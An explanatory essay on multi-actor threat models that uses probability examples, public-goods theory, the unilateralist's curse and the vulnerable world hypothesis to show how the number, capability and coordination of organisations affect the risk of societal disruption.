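# How the number, strength and coordination of powerful organisations change the risk of social disruption

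## What is a multi-actor threat model?

A threat model describes how certain actors, under certain conditions, could cause a harm. A multi-actor threat model does this for a group of organisations or states whose actions jointly determine whether the harm happens. An actor is any organisation, state or group that decides as a unit and can add to or reduce the risk, such as a ministry, a company or a militia. The harm here is a breakdown of the institutions or basic services on which a society depends. The model should give the aggregate risk, which is the chance that a breakdown of the most severe kind occurs within a stated period, whichever actor or combination of actors causes it.

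The term "threat model" is common in computer security. The US standards agency NIST defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system. AI developers have adopted the term. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes a structured process of identifying how different threat actors could use advanced AI to produce catastrophic outcomes. Both definitions suggest an attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers the phrase "risk pathway modeling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor behind them. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) keeps the older phrase but widens it to any systematic assessment of the mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe.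 A multi-actor threat model needs this wider definition because a group can do great damage even if none of its members is an attacker.

Analysts usually model threat actors one at a time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a threat actor that turns a hazard (a possible source of harm) into a harmful event, which affects a target. A short list of example actors, targets and routes of attack gives 560 combinations, from which the analyst removes implausible ones, such as low-skilled attackers targeting well-guarded defence sites. Each combination includes only one actor, so the list doesn't show whether two actors' contributions add up, whether both depend on the same supplier, or whether the second would have acted if the first had not.

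Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, explain the difference by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. If the danger is a malicious person or a careless engineer, changing that one agent's behaviour removes much of it. But they argue that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same, because the pressures on everyone else remain. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

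A multi-actor threat model also requires an assumption about who the actors are. Bales distinguishes threat models that include arguments for their assumptions about the future from conditional ones, which describe what would follow if their assumptions held. His own model is conditional on a multipolar world, in which no single actor can defy the united opposition of all the others. His threshold for dominance is so high that the world counts as multipolar even after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal.

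There is no canonical multi-actor threat model. Risk analysis and reliability engineering provide methods for calculating the probability of failure, economics provides theories of shared effort, political science provides research on war and coups, and AI governance provides the present-day case. These fields seldom cite one another and sometimes use the same word to mean different things. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join the discussion of AI risk, arguing that many of them spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody necessarily intended.

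### Four quantities that describe a group of actors

The simplest property of a group of actors is their number, but counting them is harder than it looks because actors who seem separate may fail together. Ten hospitals that run the same scheduling software are ten actors, yet one faulty update can stop all of them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several actors fail at once because they share a supplier, a method or a mistake.

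The model also describes how capability is divided among the actors. Capability means what an actor is able to do, given its money, skill, technology and access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier analysis of cyber attacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear threats, lists six components: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and available time. Capability is not quite the same as power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure favoured outcomes, including over the resistance of others. An actor's power therefore depends on what others can still do to resist, so it may not grow when every actor's capability grows at the same time.

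The third quantity is intent. Many AI harms fall between the categories writers often use, which are misuse, where someone intends harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody wanted. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum discussion about existential risk, one commenter placed negligence between the two, describing it as events that nobody intended but that somebody should have prevented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. First reports blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly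 thinking of closing the unit. The case also shows a problem with modelling a company as a single actor, since the pressure on the engineers came partly from inside the company.

The last quantity is coordination, which ranges from open conflict, through mutual indifference, to binding agreement. A race is a competition in which actors trade safety for speed because arriving first brings an advantage. Pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. Escalation occurs when each side's response to the other makes a conflict more severe. Coordination does not guarantee safety, because actors who can agree on shared safety rules can also agree to stage a coup together. A coup is one form of power seizure, in which a small group takes control of a state or society without legitimate process.

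### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold most of the total capability. Economists measure it with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each actor's fractional share. The index is 1 when one actor holds everything and 1/n when n actors hold equal shares, so for four equal actors it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one actor instead holds 70% and the other three hold 10% each, the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52.

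| Division of capability | Number of actors | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal shares | 4 | 0.25 |
| Two equal shares | 2 | 0.50 |
| One with 70%, three with 10% | 4 | 0.52 |
| One with 70%, two with 10%, a thousand sharing the last 10% | 1,003 | 0.51 |

Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so the index is a good measure of dominance but a poor measure of how many actors there are. Replacing one 10% actor with a thousand tiny ones barely changes it, though the tiny actors may matter a great deal if each can start a disaster. The index can give nearly the same value for two equal rivals as for one giant with three small followers, but few political scientists would expect those two worlds to behave the same way. It is also hard to apply because it needs a single total to divide into shares. Shares of money or computer chips are easy to calculate, but there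 is no agreed way to combine skill, equipment and patience into one number.

### Disruption and rupture

Social disruption is a breakdown, of any severity, in the institutions, services or order that a society depends on. Both a week without fuel deliveries and a civil war qualify. Societal rupture is disruption so severe that the old order does not recover by itself. Neither term has a fixed meaning in the literature, and different authors use them for very different events.

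Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, describes social disruption as the breaking down of a stable societal equilibrium or entrenched state of affairs. The equilibrium can be one of institutions, values or concepts. His examples include the mechanical ventilator, which unsettled the line between the living and the dead. He does not take the word "disruption" to imply harm. Business writers use it as praise, while the European Commission's draft law on AI used it for risks that call for caution. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, discuss deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control under the same heading, and consider scholarly debate on the ethics of social disruption to be at an early stage. A threat model needs a narrower meaning, because this one includes changes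 like birth control, which deeply changed societies but did not interrupt services such as the water supply.

Hopster's distinction between transformation and disruption helps describe the severe end of the scale. A transformation alters the foundations of a society and is hard to reverse, whereas a disruption tends to be rapid and unexpected, and leaves open what will follow. A rupture has features of both, since it breaks the old order permanently.

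The nearest established term is "collapse", which also has problems. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, reports that the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. By that definition, the end of the European colonial empires was a collapse, though few people wish it undone. *What does collapse mean and should we continue using the term* (2022), written by an ecologist, criticises books and articles for constantly using "societal collapse" and hardly ever defining it. The most extreme outcome is existential catastrophe, the term Bales uses for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and most ruptures would be far less severe.

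A rupture can also happen while shops and power stations run normally. Stead and Hobbs describe an extreme in which AI lets one actor or a small group disempower most people, in an arrangement that sustains itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The political order would have broken, perhaps permanently, so the definition has to cover institutions as well as services.

### Three ways in which contributions combine

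Suppose that each actor does some amount of harm, and that a service or institution gives way once harm reaches a threshold.

In one type of multi-actor threat model, a single actor is enough to cause a disaster. If a hundred parties camp in a dry forest and ninety-nine put out their fires, the last fire can still burn down the forest. The disaster depends on the largest single harm, and the other campers' caution does not offset it.

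In another kind of multi-actor threat, small harms accumulate. If every household on a street pours a little cooking fat down the sink, the sewer eventually blocks, even though no household poured enough to block it alone. No single household is the culprit, and one household stopping would make little difference.

The remaining possibility is that actors' responses to each other create the harm. For example, when a rumour of a petrol shortage spreads, drivers fill their tanks because they expect other drivers to do so, and the stations run dry even though deliveries were normal. Stronger responses can produce much more harm, even if the actors' starting intentions are the same. If two rivals would each do one unit of harm when left alone, and each adds half of whatever the other does, they settle at two units each, because 2 = 1 + ½ × 2. If each adds nine-tenths instead, they settle at ten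 units each. If each adds the full amount, harm grows without limit.

Economists have studied the first two arrangements in terms of protection. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, need not be the sum of what people contribute. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city's defences as an example. The city's safety depends on total effort if the wall's strength comes from the combined work of all the builders, on the weakest link if the enemy will come over at the lowest point, and on the best shot if there are several walls and only the highest matters. The campers are a weakest-link case. In such cases, *All It Takes Is One* (2021) notes, others cannot compensate for one low contributor, whereas they can when contributions are summed. The sewer is a total-effort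 case. The best-shot rule is safer because disaster requires every defence to fail.

Varian's three rules don't capture the petrol queue because they describe how efforts combine after people have chosen them, while the queue's problem is how people choose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a similar example from history. On one prominent reading of the outbreak of the First World War, railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so defensive moves by frightened states set off a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the mechanism requires neither a malicious actor nor a malfunction, since the trains ran as designed.

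Real cases mix the three. For example, a fire at one refinery may start the rumour that sends drivers to the pumps. Harms, like actors, can also interact. In Bales's polycrisis model, several AI-related harms together do far more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

### Equilibrium, collective action and hazard

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, if everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. Everyone driving on the left would also be an equilibrium.

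An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain from joint restraint or joint effort, but each gains more by leaving it to the others. For example, two shops would both like to close on Sundays, but both stay open because a shop that closed alone would lose customers to the other.

Varian compares what actors do when each chooses alone with what they would do if they coordinated. In his total-effort model, an actor choosing alone adds effort until one more unit would cost it more than it gains, ignoring the benefit to everyone else. For example, suppose two farms share a dyke. A flood would cost each farm £10,000, and a day of repairs costs £500. The first day of work lowers the chance of a flood by ten percentage points, the second by six, the third by three and the fourth by one. Those days are worth £1,000, £600, £300 and £100 to a single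 farm, so neither farmer will pay for a third day, and the equilibrium is two days of repairs. But the third day is worth £600 to the two farms together, so both would be better off if they split the bill for it. Varian also shows that when one actor has more to gain relative to its costs, that actor does all the work in equilibrium and the others benefit from the protection without contributing.

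In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds the same pattern among AI developers. He argues that companies systematically invest too little in preparing for prevention to fail, because each company bears the cost of its own preparations while the whole field benefits.

A hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. (Risk analysts use "hazard" alone to mean a source of harm.) If a boiler that still works has a 2% chance of failing in any year, its hazard rate is 2% a year. Its aggregate risk over ten years, meaning the chance that it fails at some point in that period, is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Even a small hazard rate makes disaster almost certain over a long enough period if it stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough.

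## How does total risk change with the number of actors?

Suppose that any one of n actors can cause a rupture alone, just as any one camper can burn down a forest. Each actor has a probability p of causing a rupture in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that a given actor does not cause one that year is 1 − p, so the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

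If each of a hundred independent actors has a 0.1% chance of causing a disruption in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. For five actors at 2% each, it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The totals are nearly equal because, when the individual chances are small, the total is close to the number of actors times the chance for each, which is 10% in both cases. A government that merged the hundred actors into five would reduce the total risk only if each of the five had a yearly chance below about 1.98%.

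Cutting the number of actors also does little when a rupture is already close to certain. If a thousand actors each have a 1% chance of causing a rupture in a year, the chance of at least one is 99.996%. With half as many actors, it would still be 99.3%.

### Actors who fail together

The formula holds only if the actors are independent. Suppose five actors, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year, depend so heavily on one supplier that they fail only together. The chance of any failure in a year falls from 9.6% to 2%, but any failure involves all five.

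A shared supplier can raise or lower the risk of a rupture, depending on how many failures a society can absorb. Suppose a country has five food distributors, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. If they all depend on one supplier and fail only when it does, that chance falls to 2%, so the shared supplier makes the country safer if losing any one distributor would cause a rupture. If the country could manage with only one distributor still working, a rupture requires all five to fail in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a billion (0.02⁵) if they fail independently, but still 2% with the shared supplier. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, at one every ten years.

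Recovery is also harder after a joint failure. If one distributor stops, the other four can lend it lorries and take on its customers, but nobody is left to help if all five stop, so the disruption is more likely to become a rupture.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose each distributor has a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons, and the supplier has a 1% chance of bringing down all five. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, and the chance that all five fail together is just over 1%. On average there would be five separate failures for every joint one, so a regulator with a short record of failures could easily conclude that the distributors failed independently.

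Catastrophes in which many failures interact may get too little study. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that researchers give more attention to catastrophes with a single source because those are simple to understand. He also discusses the possibility that a certain type of complexity makes a civilisation fragile enough for interacting failures to threaten its existence.

### The unilateralist's curse

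An actor may have a high p because it misjudges what it is doing, even if it is neither malicious nor careless. In 1859 a wealthy Australian grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but it took only one person who underestimated the harm to start the plague.

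*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits as an example of the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement of whether the step would do good. Even if all of them want only the common good, the group will act too often, because the most optimistic member can act alone.

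In their model, an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If an act has a true value of −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an actor goes ahead only when its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If the errors are also independent, the chance that at least one of n actors goes ahead is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which is about 50% for four actors, 58% for five and 97% for twenty.

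Actors go ahead with a very harmful act only if they overestimate its value by a large amount. If the act's true value is −3, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is less than 1% with five actors, but 74% with a thousand. Adding actors therefore makes harmful acts both more frequent and more severe.

Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and his co-authors contrast the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest estimate tends to get further above it. A large group can therefore be accurate on average and still be dangerous if the member with the highest estimate can act alone.

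How the group decides therefore matters a great deal. The table applies several decision rules to five actors with the same errors as before.

| How five actors decide | Chance that a harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a useful act (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
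| All five must consent | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse, where any member can veto an act. Harmful acts then almost never happen, but the most pessimistic member blocks useful ones more than half the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

### Should actors conform?

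To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor who could act or veto alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but this is often slow, and they may not know who the other actors are. If the dangerous act is releasing information, such as the recipe for a pathogen, sharing evidence can also spread that information.

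Actors who cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate of an act's value before going ahead. Each actor should estimate that value on the assumption that all the others have judged the act harmful, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors and a threshold of 1, the chance that the harmful act in the table goes ahead falls from about 50% to 9%. The useful act still goes ahead 94% of the time, because only one of the four estimates has to reach the threshold.

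Actors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, through existing law, a vote or an honest guess at how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. A vote limited to those able to act leaves out anyone who had already decided the act was a bad idea and so never developed the means.

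The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whose contemporaries disapproved. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, goes further and argues that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs in most areas. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back, so a general rule of deferring to others would slow progress further.

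Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference, but suggest that scientists are now much less deferential. Neither side counts good and bad unilateral acts, so the examples can't settle the matter. Some also fit the curse poorly. For instance, the essay lists Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He is a hero because he held back, so his case supports giving more people the power to stop a launch.

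One commenter on the essay questioned whether Ellsberg's colleagues were judging the common good at all, since the papers exposed the conduct of people like them. Another noted that a majority view may be weaker evidence than it seems. If 90% of a population takes its view from one guru, their agreement amounts to one opinion, and the dissenting 10% may hold more independent evidence. Similarly, in the example above, five actors who share all their errors would take the harmful act 16% of the time, the same as a single actor.

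Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions already limit the problem in much of ordinary life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangers. Armstrong would apply the principle where such protection is missing, as with rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. This rule is narrower than general conformity and avoids most of the historical objection, though it would still cover some cases where a lone dissenter is right.

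### When extra actors make a society safer

Whether a society should want fewer actors also depends on which of Hirshleifer's three rules describes its protection: weakest link, best shot or summation (Varian's "total effort").

Suppose each defender has an independent 10% chance of failing during an attack. With one defender, protection fails 10% of the time under every rule. The table shows the results for five defenders.

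| Rule | Protection fails if | Chance of failure with five defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Any defender fails | 41% |
| Summation | Three or more defenders fail | 0.9% |
| Best shot | All five fail | 0.001% |

Under the weakest-link rule, reducing the number of actors lowers the risk only if the least safe ones are removed. Closing a country's best-run laboratory won't prevent a pandemic that would have escaped from its worst. Under the best-shot rule, having more actors lowers the risk, because each extra team looking for a vaccine is another chance of finding one. Under summation, extra contributors help as long as the task doesn't grow with them. Two more households on a street could help to maintain a flood wall, but if the wall has to be longer to protect them, the gain may disappear.

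These figures again assume that the defenders fail independently. If all five defenders use the same faulty equipment and fail together, protection fails 10% of the time under every rule.

They also assume that each defender tries equally hard no matter how many others there are. Hirshleifer shows that the problem of too little effort is milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, someone who slacks lowers everyone's protection, including their own. He uses this to explain why people are unusually unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

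The best-shot rule gives everyone a reason to wait for someone else. Suppose any one of several countries could stop an asteroid. A country that acts loses 1 unit, and an impact would make every country lose 10. The countries cannot communicate, and each acts with the same probability. In equilibrium, each is indifferent between acting and waiting, which requires a 10% chance that all the others wait. With two countries, each therefore waits 10% of the time, and both wait 1% of the time. With five, each waits 56% of the time, so that the other four all wait 10% of the time (0.56⁴), and the chance that nobody acts rises to 5.6%. The countries would avoid this increase if they could agree in advance on who should act.

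Experiments support the general pattern. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), participants contributed in turn under each rule. Free riding (leaving the effort to others) was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicted.

Even when everyone's protection depends on the smallest contribution, actors may still contribute too little. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study groups whose members each know only their own costs. These groups have several equilibria, and even the best one is inefficient. Someone who expects a neighbour to build a low dyke gains nothing by building a higher one, so the expectation of low dykes can be self-fulfilling.

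### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom has also considered what would happen if an extremely large number of actors could cause a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and he expects that many cities would have been destroyed.

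Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. In the present arrangement, which he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, preventive policing and global governance are weak, and people have a wide range of motives. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

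A few actors, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and could not be deterred. If exactly one person in a million would use a given weapon, and a thousand specialists can make it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 0.1%. The chance rises to 63% if a million people can make it, and to over 99.99% if ten million can.

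At that point, changing people's motives is a poor defence. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, and he treats it as roughly equally likely that one user could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers matters only if the original number would have devastated civilisation and half that number would not. The most destructive weapon in this range would kill about eight thousand times as many people as the least destructive, and a factor of two covers about 8% of that range on a logarithmic scale.

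He puts more weight on limiting who has the means to do harm and on catching those who try. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. In the extreme case, he describes a state that fits every citizen with a device that records continuously. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output if it covered everyone in the world. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system, but notes that a full evaluation would have to include them.

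Critics have mostly doubted that the apocalyptic residual has the means to do what Bostrom fears. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) argues that a few large institutions, not lone destroyers, have the capacity for global catastrophe. It cites a 2023 review in which Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature for groups with both the motive and the ability to destroy humanity and found none. Even the motive may be rarer than it seems. Bostrom mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in Tokyo in 1995, as a group that would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons. But according to FJehn, the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members and concluded that they expected to survive an apocalypse and rule Japan afterwards.

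This is good evidence that the present risk from such groups is low. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which is about a future technology that would give them the ability they now lack. Even a cult that wanted to rule the survivors could kill a great many people.

Ćirković's criticism in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* is different. He argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed share of humanity and that totalitarian rule helps to create it, so surveillance meant to stop destructive people could produce more of them. His main example is fictional, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so the size of the effect is unknown. The worry is still reasonable, because a policy that halves the number of people with access to a weapon gains little if it doubles the share who would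 use it.

It is also possible that no such weapon exists, which is roughly what Nielsen (2023) calls the Friendly World Hypothesis in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He points out that the answer does not depend only on the laws of physics. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets. A society can therefore make itself less vulnerable by improving its defences, even if the number of possible attackers stays the same.

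### Actors who watch each other

Actors can also stop disasters that others start, which the at-least-one formula leaves out. A second laboratory may find the first one's error, and a neighbouring state may detect an outbreak that a government has missed. A simple model can include both effects by giving each actor a 2% chance per year of starting a disaster, and each of the others an independent 20% chance of stopping it in time.

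| Number of actors | Annual risk if nobody checks | Annual risk if each may stop the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The risk rises at first because each new actor adds more danger than protection. It later falls because so many actors are watching for disasters and can stop them. In this example, the risk doubles when the number of actors goes from one to five, then falls by more than four-fifths when it goes from five to twenty.

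The result depends heavily on the watchers having different blind spots. If nobody can stop a tenth of potential disasters, the risk with twenty actors is 4.4% instead of 0.6%, and adding still more actors eventually increases it. Armstrong describes such a case in research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When challenged, the researchers relied partly on reviews by colleagues with closely aligned priorities, and several such reviewers may catch little more than one would.

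Watchers also need time and a reason to act. They can do little about a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it, which is why Bostrom favours speeding up technology for monitoring outbreaks. Nielsen adds that safety is often a public good, so markets supply too little of it. Some new actors may also damage protection that others provide. FJehn reports Kallenborn and Ackerman's example of a terrorist group that is far too weak to destroy the world itself but could sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

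## When are a few strong actors more dangerous than many weak ones?

Most of the calculations so far gave every actor the same chance of causing a disaster, but real actors differ enormously. A government can pay for work that almost no one could do alone, but there are only about two hundred governments and billions of individuals. The total risk depends on whether the gap in capability outweighs the gap in numbers.

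*Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model to compare the risk of deliberate biological attacks from a few strong actors with the risk from many weak ones. The mathematics isn't specific to biology, so the same reasoning applies to any harm that takes several steps.

### The risk chain model

In the model, an actor starts with an intention and must pass N steps before the harmful event happens. Failure at any step ends the attempt. The steps are independent, so an actor with a chance s of passing each one has a chance sᴺ of passing them all.

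In the model, an actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. Extra power makes the most difference in the middle of the curve, because very weak actors nearly always fail and very strong ones nearly always pass. Power follows a power law, so the number of actors falls by the same factor every time power doubles. If n actors share a given level of power, and each has a chance s of passing each of N steps, their expected number of successes (the average if the same situation occurred many times) is n × sᴺ.

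According to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, a very powerful actor is the likely perpetrator of an attack, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a thousand weak actors and one strong actor are equally willing to cause harm. Each weak actor has a 0.1 chance of passing each step, and the strong actor has a 0.8 chance. With six steps, the weak actors have 1,000 × 0.1⁶ = 0.001 expected successes in total, while the strong actor has 0.8⁶ = 0.26. With two steps, the weak actors have 10 and the strong actor has 0.64. The weak actors still have more expected successes at three steps (1 against 0.51), but the strong actor has more at four (0.41 against 0.1).

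The next table also uses invented numbers, and it has six levels of power. Each level has twice the power of the level in the row above and a quarter as many actors. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve.

| Actors at this level | Chance of passing each step | Expected successes, one step | Expected successes, two steps | Expected successes, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.5% | 15.8 | 0.24 | Under 0.0001 |
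| 256 | 5.9% | 15.1 | 0.89 | Under 0.0001 |
| 64 | 20% | 12.8 | 2.6 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 50% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

With one step, the weakest level produces the most successes. With two steps, successes peak in the middle of the range, and with six they peak at the second-strongest level. The strongest actor is always the most dangerous individual, but extra power adds little at its level, and the four actors just below it are only slightly less capable. Of the 1,365 actors, the five strongest account for 87% of the expected successes at six steps.

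Sandberg and Nelson find that if the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy steps and a 0.1% chance of passing a hard one. The chance of passing all six is 0.06%. Making the five easy steps certain would raise it only to 0.1%, whereas making the hard step ten times easier would raise it to 0.6%. Sandberg and Nelson therefore advise defenders to keep the steps difficult and make sure nobody can easily bypass them.

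Barriers of this kind mainly reduce the risk from weak actors. In the example of a thousand weak actors and one strong one, adding a seventh step would remove 90% of the weak actors' expected successes but only 20% of the strong actor's. A society that relies on barriers alone will tend to be left with the risk from its most capable actors.

### When weak actors join forces

Weak actors can also become stronger by combining. Suppose ten weak actors merge, and their chance of passing each step rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the harm takes six steps, the ten actors working separately would have 10 × 0.1⁶ = 0.00001 expected successes. The merged group would have 0.3⁶ = 0.00073, about 73 times as many. If the harm takes only one step, the merger makes society safer, because expected successes fall from 1 to 0.3.

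Whether a merger adds to the risk depends on how much it improves performance at each step and how many steps the harm requires. Here the group is three times as good as one of its members at each step, so its overall advantage over that member is 3 times for one step, 9 times for two and 27 times for three. Because the group replaced ten separate actors, it is more dangerous than they were together only when the harm takes three or more steps. A policy of having fewer, larger organisations can therefore reduce simple accidents while increasing the risk of harm that requires a long project.

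Combining different skills has a much larger effect. Suppose a task requires passing six steps, and each of six people has a 0.8 chance of passing a different step and a 0.1 chance of passing each of the others. If they work separately, the expected number of successes is about 0.00005. If each person handles the step they are good at, the group's chance of success is 0.26, more than five thousand times as high.

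Each new member could also end a group's project by talking, quitting or attracting the police. If each of the ten merged actors had a 20% chance of ending the project in one of these ways, the project would survive only 11% of the time, and the merged group's advantage at six steps would fall from 73 times to about 8 times.

Money and members don't guarantee success at the hardest step. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, but Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the cult abandoned its original plan for using it. The attack killed 14 people, when it might have killed hundreds or even thousands.

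### Intent, deterrence and repeated attempts

These examples assume that strong and weak actors are equally willing to cause harm. Like Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord worries about weak actors because the more people can use a technology, the more likely it is that one of them will be among the few who want to cause a catastrophe. He is quoted in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, a blog post critical of his view.

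The historical record suggests that few people with the skill to do serious harm have wanted to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. We can learn less from this about people who would do harm if they had the training. In the first example, with six steps, weak actors would contribute as much to the risk as the strong actor only if they were about 262 times as likely to try.

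Deterrence could create a difference that large. Others can retaliate against a government's territory, economy and leaders, while a lone attacker who expects to die has little to lose. If fear of retaliation stopped the strong actor 999 times in 1,000, its expected successes at six steps would fall from 0.26 to 0.00026, below the weak actors' 0.001.

However, not all states have given up biological weapons. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has 185 member states, but that the United States believes Russia and North Korea still maintain offensive programmes. Deterrence affects a state's decision to use a weapon but leaves the capability in place, so it may fail in a crisis or under a new leader. This makes it hard to represent deterrence in the model as one fixed discount.

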